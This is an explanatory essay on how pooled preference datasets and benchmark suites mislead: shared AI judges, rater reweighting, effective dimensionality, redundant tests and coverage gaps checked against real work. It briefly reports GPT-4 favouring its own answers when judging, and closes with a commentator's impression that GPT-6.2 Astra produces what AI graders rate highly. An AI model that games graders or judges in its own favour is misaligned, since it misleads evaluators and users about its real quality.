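Many datasets that look separate share an AI judge. GPT-4 judged all of UltraFeedback and also OffsetBias, one of the seven parts of Skywork 80K. Liu and colleagues describe another mixture, with about 700,000 pairs from eight sources, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half of the judgements.

GPT-4 agreed with the correct answers in the RewardBench test 86 per cent of the time. If three judges were each right 86 per cent of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time:

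$$0.86^3 + 3 \times 0.86^2 \times 0.14 \approx 0.95$$

If three judges were each right 86 per cent of the time and all made the same mistakes, their majority vote would also be right only 86 per cent of the time. Three datasets with the same judge are close to this case, however different their prompts are.

These mistakes follow known patterns. Wang and colleagues explain that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. This matters for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 judged answers from 17 models, including itself. ArmoRM, the reward model used to choose the winners in nearly three-quarters of Skywork 80K, often scored answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Liu and colleagues suspected a bias and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model. They could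 spot this error because they strongly expected the larger models to be better. Errors about tone or politics would have been harder to notice, and comparing the four Magpie datasets would not have revealed them because all four would have shared the same errors.

If the same judge helps to label both the training data and a test, the test can miss that judge's errors. GPT-4 helped to decide some of the correct answers in RewardBench, so a reward model that had learned GPT-4's mistakes could be marked correct for repeating them.

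Different judges may also have a common weakness. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 responses, and compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. Both kinds of score tracked people's ratings less closely for responses that people disagreed about, and for responses of similar quality. Some of this drop would occur with any judge, because small differences in quality are hard to rank. The result still suggests that a pool of AI judges is weakest on matters of taste, where a developer most needs to know the range of opinion. The study does not measure how often two judges make the same mistake about the same response, which someone combining judges would need to know.

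### Weighting raters to match a population

Where a pool has too few raters from some group, a developer can give their judgements more weight. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* adapts a standard survey method to do this. The weight for group $s$ is

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ is its share of the raters. The developer multiplies all the weights by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each label that many times.

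In the main test, an imaginary population was split evenly between type A and type B, and type B was more likely to find a tweet offensive. The training data had six labels from type A and three from type B for each tweet. Each type's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the labels, which gives 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for type A and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for type B. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each type B label is used twice and both types contribute six labels per tweet.

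The researchers started with real labels for 3,000 tweets. They simulated the two types by shifting the chance of an "offensive" label up or down by 5 to 30 percentage points, and trained models on balanced, unbalanced and corrected data. They measured the average gap between a model's predicted probability and the true share of people who found the tweet offensive. With unbalanced data, the gap grew as the two types moved further apart. With corrected data, it stayed close to the gap for balanced data. A standard measure of accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly differed between the models, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed the problem.

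Results for hate speech were weaker. Only about a sixth of the labels were positive, and correcting the balance did not improve the predictions overall. It did seem to help on tweets where 40 to 60 per cent of people saw hate speech. The choice of raters matters most for these tweets, but there were only 360 of them.

The simulation was also a favourable case, because the type of rater explained all of the disagreement and the researchers knew everyone's type. A real developer has to guess which characteristics matter, obtain them from raters who may not answer truthfully, and find population figures for the same characteristics. If the guess is wrong, weighting will match the raters to the population on those characteristics without reducing the bias. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. If a group has only three raters and they are unusual for that group, counting each of them twice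 gives their unusual views more influence.

Like multiplicity weights, these weights can't restore a missing group, because $S_s$ is then zero and there are no labels to weight. The general part of HelpSteer3 had no raters in China, for example, so no weighting by country could make it represent users there. India had 2.8 per cent of the raters. If a fifth of a developer's users were in India, weighting would be possible, but each of those raters would count about seven times and the result would depend heavily on a few people. A developer could merge countries into larger groups until every group had some raters, but would then have to assume that the raters in each group also represent people from its missing countries.

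Weighting also does not change the prompts or responses. If both responses in a pair are secular, counting each religious rater seven times only gives more weight to their choice between two secular answers.

### From an audit to a trained model

An audit can't show what a model will learn from a pooled dataset. PRISM is among the most diverse datasets in the table by number of countries and models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used an AI judge to relabel PRISM's responses to favour one set of values at a time, but models fine-tuned on them barely moved towards those values. When the training data instead contained varied responses from a single model to the same prompts, the fine-tuned models beat the models they started from in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons.

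An audit can also find a harmful pattern without showing how much it matters. Movva and colleagues found that reversing 1,000 LMArena labels raised accuracy on a safety test from 9 to 46 per cent, where guessing would score 25, but they had to train reward models to find this out. When Cui and colleagues added three other datasets to UltraFeedback, their reward model improved by 4 to 7 points on tests from those datasets, but its accuracy on a fourth test, from a dataset they had not used for training, went from 65.1 to 65.2 per cent.

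## Benchmark suites: overlap, coverage and checks against real work

Benchmark suites pool test scores instead of training data. A pooled score can mislead because the tests may repeat one another (redundancy) or may all leave out some of the work a model will face (poor coverage). Several researchers have measured redundancy, which requires only the scores. Measuring coverage also requires something outside the suite for comparison, such as a list of the tasks people do at work, and there is less evidence on it.

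A strong correlation between scores on two tests doesn't show that the tests cover the same skills. Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 per cent on a maths test, and 40, 30 and 20 per cent on a test of writing care plans for patients. The scores correlate perfectly, so adding the second test doesn't change the ranking, but it is the only test that covers nursing. Without it, nobody would learn that even the best model usually fails at writing care plans. Similarly, in May 2021 the Facebook vaccine survey ranked the states fairly well but badly overstated the national vaccination rate.

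Low correlations don't prove good coverage either. Tests of chess, French grammar and tax law might rank models in three unrelated orders, but a suite of all three would have no tasks involving images.

### Counting separate measures

Effective dimensionality is a common summary of how much a suite repeats itself. Roughly, it is the number of unrelated tests that the suite is equivalent to. For $k$ tests,

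$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \sum_j r_{ij}^2}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation across models between scores on test $i$ and scores on test $j$. A test's correlation with itself is 1. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, writes the same quantity using the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix.

Take a suite of two maths tests and two writing tests.

| Correlation within each pair | Correlation between maths and writing | Effective dimensionality |
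|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the squared correlations contribute 4 × 1 for the tests with themselves, 4 × 0.81 within the pairs and 8 × 0.25 between the pairs. The total is 9.24, and 16 / 9.24 is 1.7. The result is below 2, although the suite tests two skills, because models that do well at maths also tend to do well at writing.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports the same figure, 1.7, for the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the AI company Hugging Face ranked models on six tests. It calculates the figure from the scores rather than the correlations, but Wang's formula gives a similar 1.78. Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlate at 0.96, although BBH tests reasoning and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

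The choice of tests still matters. Even when a suite is highly redundant across thousands of models, the order of the best few can depend on how the tests are weighted. Of 4,576 models, the one with the highest equally weighted average came 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's maths test. When Sha and Zhao drew the weights at random, a different model came first 38 per cent of the time.

A benchmark's category labels are a poor guide to how much its tests overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 20 categories of function calling, in which a model sends a request to other software, but its items behave like about 1.5 separate tests. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, including biology and economics, but models' scores by subject have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1.

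Versions of BigCodeBench, which consists entirely of programming tasks, had the highest values among the 22 benchmarks that Sha and Zhao examined. In an item-by-item analysis, one version scored 29 and MMLU-Pro scored 6.8. A developer who judged coverage by this measure would therefore choose BigCodeBench over MMLU-Pro, even though BigCodeBench doesn't test biology or economics.

The figure of 29 is also too high as a count of skills. Pass-or-fail results inflate the measure by a factor of about two, and only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions were stronger than expected by chance. Sha and Zhao treat effective dimensionality as an upper limit and a way to screen for repetition. Random errors in scores weaken correlations, so an unreliable test can appear to add new information.

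### Which models are in the sample

Effective dimensionality depends on both the set of tests and the set of models. Wang's results show how much it can change when only the models change.

| Tests | Models | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 tests | All 4,576 | 1.8 |
| The same 6 | Top 10 per cent | 3.9 |
| Those 6 and 6 older ones | All 295 with scores | 2.1 |
| The same 12 | Top half | 4.8 |
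| 31 tests in many fields | 49 leading models | 7.1 |
| The same 31 | The better-scoring models among them | 5.7 |

Small, weak models do worse than large, strong ones at nearly everything, so in a sample that mixes them, overall ability accounts for most of the differences in scores. The strongest models differ less in overall ability, which makes their particular strengths easier to see. Some of these apparent strengths may be noise, because the scores of closely matched models differ partly by luck.

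The 31 tests are the most varied set in the table. With only 49 models, even unrelated tests would correlate a little by chance, so their value would be below 31. Sha and Zhao give a formula for the value to expect from results with no pattern, which is the number of tests times the number of models, divided by their sum. Here that is 31 × 49 / 80, or about 19, which is a fairer comparison for 7.1 than 31 is. With half as many models the formula gives about 14, so the fall from 7.1 to 5.7 may come from the smaller sample rather than from greater similarity among the tests.

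A correlation can even change sign. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5. In a selected group of 188 it was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the positive figure to model size, since bigger models do better on both. Within the selected group, no average of the two tests can represent both well. Equal weights do best, and the average then correlates with each test at

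$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.64}{2}} \approx 0.42$$

A developer choosing among models like those 188 would learn more from the two scores separately.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, studied AI agents, which are models equipped with software for using tools and carrying out long tasks. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with two versions of that software for each model. They then picked 12 benchmarks one at a time, each time choosing the one least like those already picked. Each of the other 42 correlated at 0.7 or more with at least one of the 12.

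That is weaker evidence of redundancy than it may sound. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half of the variance unexplained ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). The sample is also tiny, with only 16 runs, two per model. If the two runs of each model were effectively one, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7, positive or negative, about 6 per cent of the time, and an unrelated benchmark would have a roughly even chance of correlating that strongly with at least one of 12 others. If all 16 runs were independent, the chance of at least one such correlation would be only about 3 per cent. The real figure is somewhere in between, and testing more models would be a better way to check for redundancy than testing more benchmarks.

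Shi and colleagues also found that difficult benchmarks are not always distinctive. Other benchmarks largely predicted the scores on BigCodeBench, even though its items are varied. Scores on FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialised skills, were hard to predict. The 12 benchmarks the team picked ranged from very hard to easy.

### One skill counted twice

Redundancy matters most when someone averages the scores. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, collected the scores of 51 models on 12 tests of the skills a robot needs to understand its surroundings. Scores on two tests that require the model to point to a place in an image, such as a free spot on a table, correlate at 0.86. Scores on two others, both about the relations between objects in a single image, correlate at 0.88.

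An equally weighted average gives pointing two twelfths of the total and reasoning about space in video one twelfth. This difference can decide a ranking. Suppose a smaller suite has two pointing tests and one video test. Model A scores 80 on each pointing test and 50 on video, and model B scores 50 on each pointing test and 80 on video. A averages 70 and B averages 60. If the two pointing tests count as one, both models average 65.

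When Navasardyan and Davtyan merged each of the two closely matched pairs into one score, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight places and OpenAI's GPT-4o rose nine. Developers' own reports often contain this kind of repetition too. Google's report on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, for example, includes four tests of pointing.

Merging a pair of tests counts each one as half, much as a multiplicity weight counts each listing of a person who is on two lists as half. But a person should count once in a population, whereas nobody knows how much pointing should count. If a sixth of what robots do depends on pointing, the pair's original weight of two twelfths is exactly right, and merging the tests makes the average worse. Correcting for redundancy therefore requires a target population, as measuring coverage does. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present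 their merged ranking as the correct one.

### Why scores rise together

Two tests can correlate without testing the same skill. In the robotics study, a single pattern accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the 12 tests, and it had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' performance on nine general tests. When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the effect of general ability, the average correlation between the robotics tests fell from 0.49 to 0.25, so about half of it came from general ability rather than anything specific to robotics.

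Question format can have a similar effect. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 32 models on 89 benchmarks. Scores were highly correlated across almost all the benchmarks, and the correlations partly reflected whether the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false.

To get round this, Wu and colleagues measured how well each model predicted words in ordinary text such as news, textbooks and code. For each benchmark, they identified the words that high-scoring models predicted better than low-scoring ones, then compared these sets between benchmarks. By this measure, tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning still overlapped a great deal, but tests of culture and the humanities had little in common with one another. The details are tentative because, with only 32 models and more than eight billion candidate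 words and word fragments, many will fit a benchmark's scores by chance. The result for culture still suggests that one such test is a poor substitute for another, even if their scores correlate.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares benchmarks by the internal activity they produce in a model, rather than by scores. The method runs each question through one model and uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's internal activity into recurring features. A benchmark's footprint is the set of features that its questions activate. The footprint of MATH contained 63 per cent of the features in that of GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, while GSM8K's contained only 10 per cent of those in MATH's. A correlation between scores could not reveal this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

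The paper concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K with little loss of ability to tell models apart. That may be right for ranking, but 37 per cent of GSM8K's features do not appear in MATH's footprint, so dropping it might reduce the suite's coverage. The footprints also do not show which kinds of maths people ask models to do, so even a complete overlap would only show how the tests compare with each other.

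### Reasons to keep repeated tests

The Qwen team mentions two advantages of redundancy, less noise and broader coverage within a field. The two pointing tests in the robotics study have only 100 and 200 items. For a model with the average score on each, the standard error from the choice of items is about 4.9 points on the smaller test and 3.2 on the larger. Averaging the two scores reduces the standard error to about 2.9, assuming the errors are independent, which is much lower than for the smaller test alone but only slightly lower than for the larger.

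A second pointing test also helps catch a model trained on the first test's questions, because that training would raise the model's score much more on the first test than on the second. As with surveys, comparing the two doesn't reveal errors they share, so it wouldn't detect a model trained on both tests.

Neither advantage requires counting the skill twice. A suite can keep both pointing tests, average them, and give that average a single vote.

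Cutting too many tests from a suite also makes its ranking of the best models unreliable. Wang took the stronger half of the models with scores on 12 tests and split the tests at random into two sets of six, 500 times. In 92 per cent of the splits, a different model came first on each set, and on average almost three of the top five changed. The leading models had very similar scores, so some of these changes mean little in practice.

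Wang also reports that seven of the 12 tests are enough for 90 per cent coverage, where coverage refers to variation in the 12 scores and not to the tasks a model will face. According to Wang's theory, there is a limit to how much two models with the same scores can differ in the abilities the tests measure, and more varied tests tighten that limit, but the scores provide no useful limit for abilities that none of the tests measure.

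### Tasks that suites leave out

Such gaps could arise because benchmark designers need tasks that are easy to grade and want tasks that separate good models from bad. Ease of grading favours programming, because a computer can run the code and check the result. Half of the 22 benchmarks that Sha and Zhao studied are coding tests, while programming makes up a far smaller share of people's jobs. Sha and Zhao chose benchmarks with detailed public results, so this figure describes what was available to analyse, not any one suite.

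Test designers also favour multiple choice because it is easy to grade. Ten of the 12 robotics tests use it, although a robot has to produce a location or a movement rather than choose from listed answers. Navasardyan and Davtyan cite a survey of more than 45 spatial reasoning tests, which found that they concentrate heavily on spatial relations between objects in still scenes. Adding another such test to a suite would do little to improve its coverage of moving scenes.

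Benchmark designers remove easy tasks because they want tests that separate models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what this leaves out in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

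The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Some of that fall would occur even if errors were independent, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 88.5 per cent of the time ($0.97^4$). The stricter score is still the relevant one for someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every answer.

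Visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is mainly text-based, so a model could have most of these weaknesses with little effect on its score.

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues started with failures shared on social media, then wrote new questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Models probably score higher than 96 to 98 per cent on easy questions not selected this way. The results show that a gap exists, but its size depends on how much of a user's work resembles these questions.

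Some methods for removing redundancy would widen this gap. Navasardyan and Davtyan choose tests by multiplying how widely a test spreads the models' scores by how much information it adds to the tests already chosen. If every model scores 97 per cent on a test, the first factor is close to zero, so the method discards the test however important the task is. Shi and colleagues built a compact test, Harbor-Index, from tasks that three leading models completed in no more than a third of their attempts. Choosing hard tasks is sensible for tracking progress, because scores on easy ones soon stop improving, but neither selection resembles a typical day's work.

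Another reason to inspect hard tasks closely is that human auditors rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. One task required particular labels and log messages that its instructions never mentioned. A pool of hard tasks can therefore contain many that no correct answer would pass, and averaging benchmarks with this fault does not remove it.

### Choosing tasks from an outside frame

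According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), OpenAI used gross domestic product as its key economic indicator in building GDPval, a test made up of real work products such as legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. This gives the test a sampling frame that doesn't depend on what earlier benchmarks contained.

That frame still has gaps. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes GDPval's occupations as mainly digital and far from representative of the American workforce. Even for the occupations GDPval includes, the tasks may cover only part of the job. In one task, the model acts as a police firearms training coordinator and writes a report on buying new rifles, which is real work but doesn't require being able to train anyone to shoot.

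Output is also only one way to weight occupations. An industry that produces 10 per cent of national output with 3 per cent of the workers counts more than three times as much in a test weighted by output as in one weighted by jobs. Weighting by what people ask AI models to do would give a third set of weights, so a suite could match any one of these populations and misrepresent the other two.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reject the economy-wide approach. They argue that AI's effects will be very uneven, and that a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and worked with 14 specialist data suppliers to make the tasks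 representative of each field.

This is a legitimate target population for someone tracking the most advanced AI, but it leaves out users such as a city government choosing a model. The disagreement between GDPval and GDPx is mostly about what a suite should represent, so analyzing their scores could not settle it.

### A check against one organisation's work

Researchers can compare a suite's scores with how well models do actual work, instead of comparing its contents with a list of jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is well placed to do this because its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and its staff have begun giving their own work to models.

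In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index with roughly equal scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in the comparison met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A tie on a pooled index can hide opposite differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the index by subject for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing software would have chosen wrongly, even if every benchmark in the index was accurate.

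In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest other reasons why benchmark results may differ from performance on real work. Designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people, and they often restrict them to work that is easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. Each of these can affect most of the benchmarks in an index, so averaging them does not remove the shared error.

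The earlier results are a reason not to read too much into the 17 points. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 per cent on Epoch's tasks. These models were also only two points apart on the index at the time. The index and the tasks agreed about this pair but disagreed about the next pair a few weeks later. Two comparisons are too few to estimate how well the index predicts performance at work.

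Epoch's tasks have several strengths as an outside reference. They come from work its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to find the relevant background and use tools, and people grade the results by the standards they apply to each other's work. Developers are also less likely to have trained models on one organisation's internal work than on a well-known public benchmark.

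However, the tasks have a narrow frame as a sample of all work. For a forerunner of the test, described in Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job*, a researcher chose three tasks, strongly favouring his own work and looking for ones that would be hard for AI. The later collection is broader, but it still comes from one employer in one line of work. Epoch's tasks are therefore more like an unusually careful survey of one workplace than the national count of vaccine doses. They are good evidence about the kind of research and writing Epoch does, but weaker evidence about accountancy or customer service.

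Tests by other organisations have different frames.

| Test | Where the tasks come from | Number of tasks | Some work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mainly digital occupations, chosen with reference to national output | Not given here | Most manual work |
| GDPx | 11 fields where advanced AI may matter most | 206 | Government, real estate |
| AA-Briefcase | Four long office projects | 91 | Anything unlike those projects |
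| Epoch's tasks | One research organisation | Not given here | Other employers' work |

The number of tasks can exaggerate how much of the working world a test samples. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase from four projects that each last several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Tasks in the same project share files and background, so a model that misunderstands the project may fail several of them together. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview many people in a few neighbourhoods, and they divide the sample size by

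$$1 + (m - 1)\rho_c$$

where $m$ is the number of people in each neighbourhood and $\rho_c$ is the correlation between neighbours' answers. AA-Briefcase has about 23 tasks per project. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the 91 tasks would be as informative as about 17 unrelated ones. More tasks from the same four projects would add little.

The best model depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues found it weak at software engineering. Faisal found it the most consistent model on Humanity's First Exam, at 92.4 per cent, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Each result can be correct for its own tasks, since one model may be better than another at chip design and counting coffee mugs but worse at planning a research project. A developer who averaged the three results would be mixing target populations,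 as can happen with pooled preference datasets.

The method of grading may also matter. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that most user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, and that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, benchmarks with AI graders would all overrate it, while Epoch's human graders would not make that error. This is one commentator's impression, drawn from users who chose to give feedback. Researchers could test it by having human and AI graders score the same work and comparing the results.
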